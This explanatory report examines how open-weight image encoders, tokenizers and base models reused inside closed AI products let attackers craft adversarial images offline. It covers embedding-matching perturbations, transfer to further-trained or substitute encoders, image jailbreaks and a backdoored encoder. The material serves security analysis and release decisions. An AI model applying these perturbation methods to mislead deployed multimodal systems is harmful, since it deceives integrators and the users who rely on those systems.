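# Releasing open-weight components that end up inside closed frontier systems

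## How closed AI products are built from separate parts

People can use a closed AI product only through an app or a programming interface, because the company keeps the product's trained parameters, or weights, secret. A product that handles pictures as well as text usually combines several components, and some may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

Suppose a company publishes an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the same encoder or a close relative processes the pictures people upload to a chatbot whose language model is secret. An attacker who wants the chatbot to misread a picture can download the encoder and experiment on it for months without querying the chatbot. The attacker still lacks access to the rest of the system, so how much this helps depends on how much of the system's work the encoder does and how closely the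 downloaded copy matches the one in use.

### One image and one sentence through the system

Outsiders cannot inspect the parts of a closed product, but open models with the same layout show how the stages fit together. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta with about 30 billion parameters, is a convenient example because *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) gives the size of nearly every stage. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels and asks what is written on the sign in it.

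The encoder cuts the photograph into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Its 50 layers (about 1.8 billion parameters) turn each patch into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that describes the patch, taking its surroundings into account. A further step merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one "visual token", leaving 256. The language model cannot process the encoder's format, so a projector of a few layers converts each token into a list of 6,656 numbers, the size the language model uses. Engineers often call the projector a vision adapter, though "adapter" more commonly means a small set of weights added to a base model to change its behaviour.

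The question instead goes through a tokenizer, which uses a fixed procedure and a fixed vocabulary to split it into words and fragments of words. Muse Glimmer reuses the tokenizer from Meta's earlier Llama 4, with a vocabulary of 200,000 ordinary entries and 2,048 special ones. The language model then looks up a list of 6,656 numbers for each piece. That lookup table is part of the language model, so someone who has only the tokenizer can tell how the product splits text but not how the model represents the pieces.

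Both streams meet in the language model, which has 52 layers and about 25 billion parameters and writes the answer one token at a time. It processes the two kinds of token in the same way. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a report on a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model with the same layout, describes the language model as taking in the projected image tokens "exactly like text tokens". A commercial product may add filters, which are separate classifiers or rules that check the upload before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. An attacker who has downloaded the encoder has no copy of these filters to test attacks on.

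*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) tested how much visual recognition happens in the encoder. The researchers joined the encoder from Kimi K2.6 (about 400 million parameters) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. A simple linear test on the projector's output could already tell object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. The visual concepts were mostly formed before they reached the language model, which put them into words. If the encoder made an error, little in the later parts of the system would correct it.

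That result comes from a language model whose weights were not changed to handle pictures, and one trained on images from the start may do more of the visual processing itself. The language model can also answer a good share of questions about pictures from its own knowledge. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with images, GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without seeing the pictures and 56.8% with them.

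### Why developers reuse parts, and often freeze them

The main reason is cost. Google trained SigLIP 2, a widely used encoder, on 40 billion pairs of images and text, which *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) converts to about 10 trillion image tokens. A developer who downloads the encoder benefits from that training without paying for it.

Many developers then freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest. The developers of VectraYX-Vision did so by default with an earlier SigLIP encoder, because the projector and the language model gave them enough room to adapt with the data they had, and because freezing halved the memory that training needed for intermediate results. Meta kept its published Perception Encoder frozen throughout the training of Muse Glimmer. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes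 frozen image and sound encoders in most of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models. Freezing also helps an attacker, because if the encoder came from a public download, the part inside the product is the same as the public file, apart from some rounding where the developer has compressed it to run faster.

Developers have not settled on whether to freeze the image encoder, however. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that comparisons of frozen and unfrozen encoders have given mixed results, though its own experiment found a large improvement from training the Gemma 4 image encoder further. Brown and colleagues describe a general shift from freezing the encoder to updating it, and some recent models go further. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with the language model, while the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 replaces the encoder with a single 35-million-parameter matrix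 that feeds image patches straight into the language model.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether training the encoder separately helps. With total computation held equal, an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as one trained beforehand, and more advance training did not help even when they left its computation out of the total. Removing the encoder did lower performance. In one comparison, the average score on questions about images fell from 44.4 to 39.0. Their language models had at most 6.4 billion parameters and they trained every encoder themselves, so these results don't settle whether the best public encoders help in the largest products. If separate training doesn't help at that scale either, there is less technical reason to build on somebody else's encoder, and fewer future products will contain one.

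### What the attacker knows, and why gradients matter

Security researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows all the system's parameters. An attacker with black-box access knows none of them and can only send inputs and see the outputs. With partial white-box access, the attacker knows all the parameters of some components and none of the others. Intermediate access is usually called "gray-box", but that term is broader. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to anything between the two extremes, including an attacker who knows a model's design but none of its parameters.

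The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) comes closer to the situation of the downloaded encoder, because it covers gray-box attackers, who may know the image encoder but not the full language model. Jain, Arık and Thakur call this assumption particularly relevant because developers so often combine open parts with proprietary ones. Researchers have studied gray-box attacks much less than black-box or white-box ones. Of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates, only 4 are purely gray-box, while 36 are black-box, 16 are white-box and 9 are mixed. The survey leaves out work that has not passed peer review, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

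Knowing the parameters helps an attacker mainly because it lets them compute the gradient. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and a slight change to one input number slightly changes the output. The gradient lists, for every input number, which way and how strongly the output moves when that number increases slightly. A colour photograph of 448 by 448 pixels contains about 600,000 numbers. Anyone with the parameters can compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network, which takes little more computation than running it.

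Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why the gradient is so useful to an attacker. The attacker changes every number in the image by an amount too small to see, each in the direction the gradient indicates. Each change has little effect alone, but hundreds of thousands of them in the same direction add up to a large shift in the output. Changes about as large as the smallest step in colour value that an ordinary image file can store were enough to make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Experimenters limit the perturbation with a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow to any pixel, written as a fraction of the colour scale (16/255, for instance).

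Random noise of the same size has very little effect because about half of its changes push in the wrong direction, and they mostly cancel out. The system that Lee and colleagues built on GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's successor, showed no clear overall loss of accuracy under moderate noise or moderate changes of brightness and saturation, but severe noise lowered its accuracy by 21 points. A product can therefore work reliably in everyday use and still be vulnerable to an attacker who has a gradient. Researchers disagree about the cause of this vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. A later explanation, which NIST also mentions, is that models rely on patterns that humans do not perceive.

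Gradients are harder to use on text than on images. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but tokens have no intermediate values, so a gradient does not translate directly into a new sentence. A tokenizer is also just a procedure and a word list, with no trained layers to take a gradient through, so publishing one reveals different information from publishing an encoder.

An attacker who has none of the parameters can still estimate sensitivities by trial and error. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, according to NIST. But every query passes through the company's servers, where the company can count it, charge for it or close the account.

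An attacker who has only the encoder can compute the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels, but not the gradient of the final answer, because the projector and the language model are secret. They can therefore look for a small change to the image that makes the encoder's output resemble that of another picture, or that moves it far from the correct one, but they cannot aim directly at a particular sentence in the answer. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *PA-Attack* for targeting the encoder anyway: many models share the same one, it is far smaller than the language model and so takes less compute to attack, and every task that involves an image depends on it.

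### Exact, further-trained and similar parts

So far the downloaded encoder has been the one inside the product. It may not be.

In the simplest case, the product contains the exact published part. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, works this way. Its SigLIP encoder stayed frozen while the rest of the system trained, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). If a closed product were built like this, an attacker could calculate the encoder's response to any picture almost to the last digit. They would have to guess how the product resizes or compresses an upload before encoding it, and the later stages would still be secret.

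Developers often start from published weights and train them further. InternVL3, another open model, adapted its encoder through joint training with the language model. *VisionPangu* (2026) then took its encoder from a small InternVL3 model and trained it again, so at least two rounds of further training separate it from the original. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) counts knowledge of a model's parameters from before such further training as partial access. Gradients from the earlier copy approximate those of the final model, but how closely depends on how far the later training moved the weights, which an outsider cannot see.

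The product's encoder may instead be only similar to the published one, a different network that does the same job and was perhaps trained in the same way on comparable data. An attacker can then use the published encoder as a substitute model (called a "surrogate" in papers) to prepare an attack before trying it on the real system. If the attack also works there, it has transferred. According to the explanation NIST reports, attacks transfer because models trained separately for the same task learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories. In an early experiment with handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples prepared on a network of its own kind, and 40.9% of those prepared on a network trained to resist such attacks. These networks were tiny by present standards, and the second differed in more than its weights,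 so the figures are weak evidence about today's products, but they illustrate that an attack can work about half as often after transfer and still be serious.

The difference matters for anyone deciding whether to publish, because the relevant risk is the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do. If a product's encoder is only similar to the published one, attackers could probably have used another public encoder as the substitute, so the release adds little risk. A release gives attackers something no substitute fully replaces if the product contains the exact part. It is hard to tell from the outside which is true, because an attack prepared on a public encoder can succeed against a closed product whether the product's encoder is an exact copy, a further-trained version or only distantly related.

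### Releasers and integrators

The party that publishes a component is the releaser, and the party that builds it into a product is the integrator. Sometimes one company is both. Meta released the encoder and tokenizer that it later put into Muse Glimmer, and Google DeepMind uses the same tokenizer in its open Gemma 4 models and its closed Gemini models. Such a company has a reason to be careful, because its release may make its own product easier to attack.

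The company that releases a component is often not the one that integrates it into a product. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, the encoder came from the developers of Kimi, the language model came from the developers of GLM, and a team at a third company, Baseten, trained the projector that connects them. Open weights are meant to allow such combinations. When someone attacks a product assembled this way, the harm falls on the integrator and its users, while the releaser may lose nothing and may never learn of the attack.

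The ability to make repairs is also split between integrators and releasers. An integrator can train the encoder further, replace it or put filters around it, but this takes work, and a new encoder needs at least a new projector. A releaser can publish a better version but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Flaws in a component can also carry over into the systems that use it. Jain and colleagues describe work by Liu and Zhang (2025), who planted a hidden fault in an image encoder and found that it caused models built on the encoder to produce false descriptions. If that had been a popular public encoder, its releaser would have needed to warn every integrator, but integrators of closed products have no general obligation to disclose which parts they use.

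## Which published parts are known to be inside closed products

Companies have confirmed that some closed products use published tokenizers and that others were developed from published base models. There is less evidence, most of it old, that closed products use published image and sound encoders, the parts that would give an attacker useful gradients.

| Published part | Closed product | Match | Who established it |
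|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss tokenizer | GPT-4o, o4-mini | Exact, apart from added formatting tokens | OpenAI |
| Gemma tokenizer | Gemini 2.5 | Exact | Google |
| Gemma tokenizer | Gemini 2.0, Gemini 3 Pro preview | Exact | An outside developer, from Google's software |
| T5 text encoder | Imagen (2022) | Exact | Google |
| Whisper speech recogniser | ChatGPT's voice feature (2023) | Exact or further-trained | OpenAI |
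| Kimi K2.5 base model | Composer 2 and 2.5 | Further-trained | Users, then Cursor |
| Qwen base models | Airbnb's support tools | Customised, in ways not specified | Airbnb |
| Gemma 4 encoders, SigLIP, Perception Encoder | Google's and Meta's current closed models | Not established | Nobody |
| Any published tokenizer | GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude 5 | Not established | Nobody |

### Tokenizers

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with their tokenizer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this tokenizer extends the one used for "other OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI o4-mini". It adds special tokens for the chat format, which mark where a message begins and who wrote it, bringing the vocabulary to 201,088 tokens. Both tokenizers therefore split ordinary text the same way, and anyone can see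 how GPT-4o would split a given sentence. The words "such as" suggest that other models of the period used the same tokenizer, but OpenAI named only these two.

The gpt-oss models resemble OpenAI's closed models in other ways. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous biological and chemical material from the training data, and trained the models to reason with techniques similar to those behind o3. It also describes their personality as similar to that of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI does not describe any shared weights, so gpt-oss as a whole is only similar to the closed models, though its tokenizer matches theirs almost exactly. Because gpt-oss handles only text, it provides no information about OpenAI's image encoders. It includes a trained lookup table for nearly the same vocabulary as the closed models, and researchers have searched that table for traces of OpenAI's training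 data.

Google's statement that Gemma 4 shares a tokenizer with Gemini is similarly narrow, since the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* refers only to Gemini 2.5. It gives the vocabulary size as about 262,000 entries. Evidence for other Gemini versions comes from a tool that Google gives developers for counting tokens on their own computers. An outside programmer translated the tool into another programming language, and the translation's documentation, Docs.rs' *gemini-tokenizer*, lists Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro as using the Gemma 3 tokenizer. This evidence is second-hand, but Docs.rs' *gemini-tokenizer 0.2.0* names the file in Google's official software that matches each Gemini model to its tokenizer, so readers can check the claim.

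Tokenizers are the best documented parts, probably because companies charge by the token and customers want to know what a request will cost before they send it. Customers can work out that cost without a copy of the image encoder.

None of these statements covers the current generation of models. OpenAI's dates from a year before GPT-6. Google's *Class LocalTokenizer*, the documentation for its token-counting tool, warns that the tool's compatibility with future Gemini versions depends on the open-source tokenizers for those versions, so it doesn't promise that Gemini 4 keeps the old one. Neither company's statements apply to Anthropic's Claude 5. A developer may well keep a tokenizer that works, but OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it is only an assumption that a new generation uses the previous one's tokenizer.

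### Encoders

The clearest documented case is Imagen, a Google system that generates pictures from written descriptions, presented in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022). Imagen passed each description through T5-XXL, a text encoder that Google had already published, and kept the encoder frozen. Other networks, which Google did not publish, turned the resulting embeddings into a picture. The exact match between Imagen's encoder and the public one had little practical consequence at the time, because Google offered no public demonstration through which an attacker could submit descriptions. But it shows that a leading developer was willing to build a closed system around an unaltered public encoder.

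When OpenAI added voice conversations to ChatGPT in September 2023, it announced that Whisper, its published speech recogniser, would transcribe what users said. The language model received only the transcript, so someone who tampered with a recording could change the words but could not feed the model arbitrary embeddings, as an attacker might hope to do with an image encoder. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o to take in sound directly, so the 2023 arrangement is poor evidence about its later voice products.

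The best source on Google's current models is the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, which compares at least one part, the tokenizer, across Google's open and closed models. It describes the design and size of the Gemma 4 encoders (150 or 550 million parameters for images, 305 million for sound) but does not state whether Gemini uses them. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Google designed Gemma 4 for phones, laptops and similar hardware, and compressed the sound encoder to 87 megabytes. Saving space matters less in the data centres where Gemini runs. But Google titled its first Gemma report *Gemma: Open models based on Gemini research and technology*, so the encoders in the two families may well have a common ancestor or similar training data. It is a reasonable guess that the encoders are similar, but the Gemma 4 report does not give the evidence needed to conclude that they are identical.

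Gemma 3 contains SigLIP, and Muse Glimmer contains Meta's Perception Encoder. Both models are open-weight, so their use of these encoders makes reuse in a closed model plausible but doesn't document it.

Documents don't yet show whether the encoder in any of the leading closed models is identical to a published one or only similar to it. Estimates of the danger from publishing an encoder therefore have to allow for both possibilities.

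### Whole base models

Sometimes the published part is nearly the whole system. In March 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the coding assistant Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and kept its weights secret. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Anysphere to explain them. The company then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

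The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor adapted its base model, Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted the company's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It then continued the model's general training on a large body of mostly code, first on passages of about 32,000 tokens and later on passages of up to 256,000, and finished this stage with a short round of training on specific coding tasks. It also added new layers, trained from scratch, that let the model produce text faster. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model worked through simulated coding sessions, and Cursor adjusted all of the model's parameters according to how good the results were.

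Composer 2 is therefore a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5. Someone who downloads Kimi has the starting values of nearly all of Composer's parameters, but not their final values. It is hard to judge how much the two models differ. eWeek reported that Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, put the base model's share of the total computation at about a quarter. That would mean Cursor used around three times as much computation on the model as Moonshot had. For Composer 2.5, the next version, which also started from Kimi K2.5, Cursor put its own training's share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

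These percentages measure training effort, not how much the model changed. A long period of training can leave most of a model's behaviour intact, while a short one can completely change a particular behaviour. The reinforcement learning included a common penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model. That reference is normally the model at the start of reinforcement learning, so the penalty would not have kept Composer close to the original Kimi. Outsiders also cannot repeat the training to see its effect, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5. Establishing how much a copy of Kimi helps an attacker against Composer would require a direct comparison of the weights or careful tests of attacks on both models.

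In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had requested documents and briefings from Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that had cost it at least $5,000 each to run.

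The committees' leaders, both Republicans, were arguing for a national effort to build American alternatives, and their broader warnings reflect that aim. The details about Airbnb and DoorDash are more reliable because they come from the companies themselves, but "customised" is ambiguous. Airbnb could have retrained the weights, attached an adapter, or left the model as it was and written instructions for it. In the last case, an attacker could download an exact copy of the language model behind the assistant. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. A stock-taking tool may never process anything that an outsider sends. These are ordinary business products, so they are weak evidence about how the leading AI companies build their flagship models.

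Cursor's connection to Kimi is well documented for Composer 2 and 2.5, but it may not hold for every model the tool now offers. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) presented Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early look at what the two could build together. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on November 30.

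### How outsiders infer lineage

When a company does not name the parts in its product, outsiders look for traces of them. The most direct trace is a name left in the software, such as the references to Kimi in Cursor. This is usually good evidence, since a developer has little reason to plant a rival's name, but the name is easy to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

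Token counts provide a more systematic test. Many services report how many tokens each request used, so an investigator can send varied texts and compare the counts with a published tokenizer's. Most tokenizers treat common English words alike but differ on rare names, code and less widely used languages. If the counts agree on thousands of such texts, the product very probably uses that tokenizer or a close variant. Researchers can also check whether a model behaves oddly when given particular tokens from the published vocabulary.

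But a shared tokenizer is weak evidence of shared weights. Gemma 4 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.5, and gpt-oss has the same one as GPT-4o, but all four are different models. Counting tokens works even less well for images. Gemma 4 can represent a picture with a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. A closed product with the same limits might have a similar layout, but another developer could also choose those limits for an unrelated encoder.

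Asking a model what it is gives poor evidence, because language models learn from text that other models wrote and can pick up the wrong name from it. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Google removed "mistaken self-identification data" from Gemma 4's later training.

Investigators can also compare behaviour, for example by checking whether two models make the same unusual mistakes or give similar probabilities to the same next words. Models with a common ancestor often share these similarities, but so do models trained on the same data or on each other's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers collected the outputs of American models on a large scale to reproduce their abilities. A model trained that way could closely resemble an American one without containing any of its weights. Extensive further training can cause the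 opposite error by removing similarities that would have revealed a real connection.

Comparing the weights themselves would avoid most of these problems, but outsiders can't get a closed product's weights. The best available approach is therefore to combine several kinds of trace and treat a tokenizer match as evidence about the tokenizer alone. In Cursor's case, the company confirmed that the users were right. That one success doesn't tell us how often such guesses are right, since a wrong guess may attract little notice and a company can decline to answer a correct one.

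Finding no trace of a published component in a closed product is also weak evidence that it isn't there. Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them, IANS reported. So no contract or payment could have revealed their use of the models, and even the developers may not have known who was using them.

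## Theory of attacking a system through one known part

A secret language model can use only what the image encoder passes to it. If two different pictures produce exactly the same embeddings, nothing after the encoder can distinguish them, so keeping the later parts secret makes no difference. This argument holds completely only if the attacker has an exact copy of the encoder and finds a perfect match. In practice the copy, the match, or both are usually approximate, and the attack's success then depends on how large the errors are.

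### An exact copy of the encoder

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example in which a model describes a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. Call the tank picture x, a picture of an ambulance b, and a slightly altered version of the tank picture a. Write E for the encoder and G for everything after it, including the projector and the language model. The product's answer to a question q about the tank is then G(E(x), q). Suppose the attacker finds an altered picture for which

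E(a) = E(b).

Then G(E(a), q) = G(E(b), q) for every question and for every possible G. The attacker doesn't need to know G, and the company could replace its language model without breaking the match. (If the model picks its words partly at random, the two pictures produce the same probabilities, though not always the same words.)

The argument covers only the parts that work from the encoder's output. A person, or a filter that examines the pixels with a different network, could still recognise the tank. A match also lets the attacker disguise one picture as another, but gives no new power over the model. The product treats the altered tank exactly as it would treat the ambulance, so it will refuse any request with picture a that it would refuse with picture b.

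To look for such a picture, an attacker turns the equation into a distance and makes it as small as possible:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(b)‖, where no pixel changes by more than ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Anyone with the encoder's parameters can compute the gradient of this distance, because G doesn't appear in it. The idea dates from about 2016, when *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues) showed that changes too small to notice could make a network's internal representation of one photograph mimic that of another.

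How closely an attacker can match a target representation depends on how many numbers the encoder outputs. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports that pairs of images with nearly identical representations and completely different content are straightforward to construct. But those representations came from near the end of a classifier and usually held far fewer numbers than the image, so many different images had to share almost the same one. The encoders in chatbots output many more numbers. Muse Glimmer's encoder turns a picture of about 600,000 numbers into 1,024 lists of 1,536 numbers, or about 1.6 million in all. An exact match would have to satisfy more equations than there are pixel values to adjust, so in general the attacker can only get a near match.

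A near match doesn't by itself guarantee the same prediction, as an exact match does. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, require a distance below some small bound and aim for the same prediction from whatever classifier follows the encoder. Whether they get it depends on how strongly the later parts react to the remaining difference. If G never magnifies a difference by more than a factor K, a mismatch of η can move each of its output scores by at most K × η, and the product will still answer "ambulance" if that answer led the others by more than twice this amount. An outsider can't measure K or the lead, so the secrecy of the later parts does give some protection here.

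The direction of the remaining difference also matters, as *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) found with CLIP, a widely used encoder that OpenAI published. CLIP places the embeddings of pictures and captions in one shared space, but in separate regions of it. Sawai and Zhou altered 350 photographs so that their embeddings moved towards that of a short text naming another object. At its best, this attack made a captioning model describe the chosen object in 44.0% of cases, by a lenient test that counted any result among the ten closest matches out of 1,000. When they also kept the embeddings on the picture side of the space, the figure rose to 57.4%. Both versions fooled a simple classifier every time, so an attacker who tests only on a classifier could badly overestimate the effect on a product that writes sentences.

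The reason for this difference is still unclear. The captioning model's training on embeddings of pictures does not seem to explain it, because success was also higher on the picture side (72.0%) than on the text side (57.4%) with a captioning model trained on embeddings of text.

Some attackers will accept any wrong answer. They can drop the target picture and push the encoder's output as far as possible from where it started. That change might fade before it reaches the answer. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can't vanish in the projector if the projector is a single matrix that flattens no direction completely. If the encoder's output moves by at least Δ, the projector's output moves by at least σ × Δ, where σ (the matrix's smallest singular value) is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales any direction. When σ is close to zero, this guarantees very little.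 The proof also doesn't cover a projector with several layers, such as Muse Glimmer's, or show that a change in the language model's input will alter its answer.

### A further-trained encoder

Now suppose the integrator trained the published encoder further, so that the product contains a changed version, E′. The attacker can still compute distances only with E. For any picture z, define the drift as the distance between the two encoders' outputs:

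D(z) = ‖E′(z) − E(z)‖.

The triangle inequality states that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. Going from E′(a) to E′(b) by way of E(a) and E(b) gives

‖E′(a) − E′(b)‖ ≤ D(a) + ‖E(a) − E(b)‖ + D(b).

The mismatch inside the product is therefore at most the mismatch the attacker measured, plus the drift on the altered picture, plus the drift on the target. Suppose unrelated pictures are typically 10 units apart and the attacker has brought the altered tank to within 1 unit of the ambulance. If the drift is 0.5 on each picture, the mismatch in the product is at most 2, and the attack has a good chance of working. If the drift on the altered tank is 6 and the drift on the ambulance is still 0.5, the limit rises to 7.5, which gives the attacker almost no assurance that the attack will work. Rearranging the inequality shows that in this second case the two pictures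 must be at least 6 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 units apart inside the product.

Drift doesn't always hurt the attacker. If further training rotated every embedding in the same way, the drift could be large for all pictures while the distances between them stayed the same, so the altered tank would still match the ambulance. The attack weakens when training moves the two pictures' embeddings apart.

It probably will, because integrators train mostly on ordinary pictures. That training keeps the encoder's output useful for those pictures but does little to constrain its output for anything else. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that the noise in adversarial images is very unlikely to occur in natural ones. The attacker has also searched an enormous number of possible perturbations for one that works especially well on E, and some of that success probably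 comes from quirks of E that E′ no longer has. The ambulance picture didn't come from such a search, so its drift should be closer to that of an ordinary picture.

Mei and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can run with different versions of CLIP. One version, FARE, was trained further to resist attacks. With the original CLIP, images prepared against that encoder cut the model's captioning score from 115.5 to 3.7. With FARE, the model scored 102.4 on ordinary images and 100.4 on the same altered ones. The further training therefore lowered the score on ordinary images by about a tenth and removed nearly all of the attack's effect. These scores measure caption quality, not distances between embeddings, so they are indirect evidence about drift, but they fit the argument well.

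The protection was much weaker in the other direction. Images prepared against FARE cut the score of the model using the original CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. Mei and colleagues suggest that a resistant encoder forces the attack to make larger changes to what the picture appears to contain, and that these changes also affect other encoders. A company that published a hardened encoder but used the ordinary one in its product could still help attackers considerably.

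Most integrators train an encoder further only to improve its performance, and this seems to protect a product much less than training against attacks. When Lei and colleagues further trained six small encoders along with a new classifier, attacks prepared on the original encoders still produced the attacker's chosen answer in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the encoder. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) had earlier reported that a less demanding attack, which only needed to cause some error, also survived further training of the whole encoder.

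Lei and colleagues attribute their result to the encoder's parameters, which changed very little during further training because they had almost settled beforehand. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) also says that the success of such attacks depends on stable parameters, and it describes the attacker's position as "quasi-white-box". If that is right, the results may not extend to a large commercial product, whose developer might train the encoder for much longer and together with the language model. The classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked also chose among only ten categories. An attack on such a coarse choice can tolerate a larger mismatch between the original and further-trained encoders than an attack on a detailed description of a picture can.

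### A different encoder

If the published encoder is only a substitute for the one in the product, the two may produce lists of different lengths, which leaves the drift between them undefined. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacker's problem into two conditions. The altered picture must change the output of the victim's encoder, not just the substitute's, and that change must then pass through the victim's projector and language model and alter the answer. An attacker with an exact copy of the encoder can check the first condition on their own computer. With a substitute, the attack can fail at either stage, and an attacker who sees only a correct answer from the product can't tell which.

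Zhang and colleagues suspected that attacks fail partly because models rely on different regions of the same picture. They ranked each picture's patches by importance to each model and compared the top fifth of the two rankings. They scored the overlap by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two sets chosen at random would score about 0.11, because on average 4% of all patches would be in both and 36% in at least one. The rank correlation compares the whole rankings and is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relationship.

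| Rankings compared | Overlap of the top fifth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and larger CLIP | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and smaller CLIP | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA and larger CLIP | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and smaller CLIP | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and text-guided ranking | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA and text-guided ranking | 0.223 | 0.325 |
| Two random rankings | about 0.11 | about 0 |

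Most of these pairs agree little more than chance. The text-guided ranking, which uses CLIP to find the patches most relevant to a written description of the picture, does best, with about twice the chance level of overlap with LLaVA. When Zhang and colleagues hid those patches, LLaVA's captions lost more of their important words than when they hid the same number of patches at random.

They then built an attack that concentrates on the text-relevant regions. Its success rate was 55.4% against LLaVA and 41.2% against InternVL3, compared with 46.0% and 31.6% for the best earlier method. This suggests that targeting these regions helps an attack transfer. But the new attack also had a different objective from the earlier ones, so the choice of regions may not account for the whole gain.

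The row for LLaVA and the larger CLIP shows why the overlap scores need cautious reading. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder of this size, yet the two rankings agree no more than random ones would. Mei and colleagues still ruined LLaVA's captions with images prepared on the encoder alone, so disagreement about which regions matter isn't enough to stop an attack. The rankings show roughly where each model directs its attention, but a perturbation can affect the answer in other ways.

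### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally when attacks carry over from one model to another. It seeks to explain why two earlier studies, one of them led by Schaeffer, failed to transfer image jailbreaks (pictures that make a model ignore its safety training) between vision-language models, although text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. Its explanation depends on where the attack takes place. An attack on the input changes the pixels or words a model receives, while an attack on the representation changes the numbers inside the model.

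The proof compares two networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them, w · φ(x). The second applies an invertible transformation, such as a rotation, to the list and adjusts its weights to compensate. This half of the proof is true almost by definition, since an altered input must do exactly the same harm to two networks that compute the same function.

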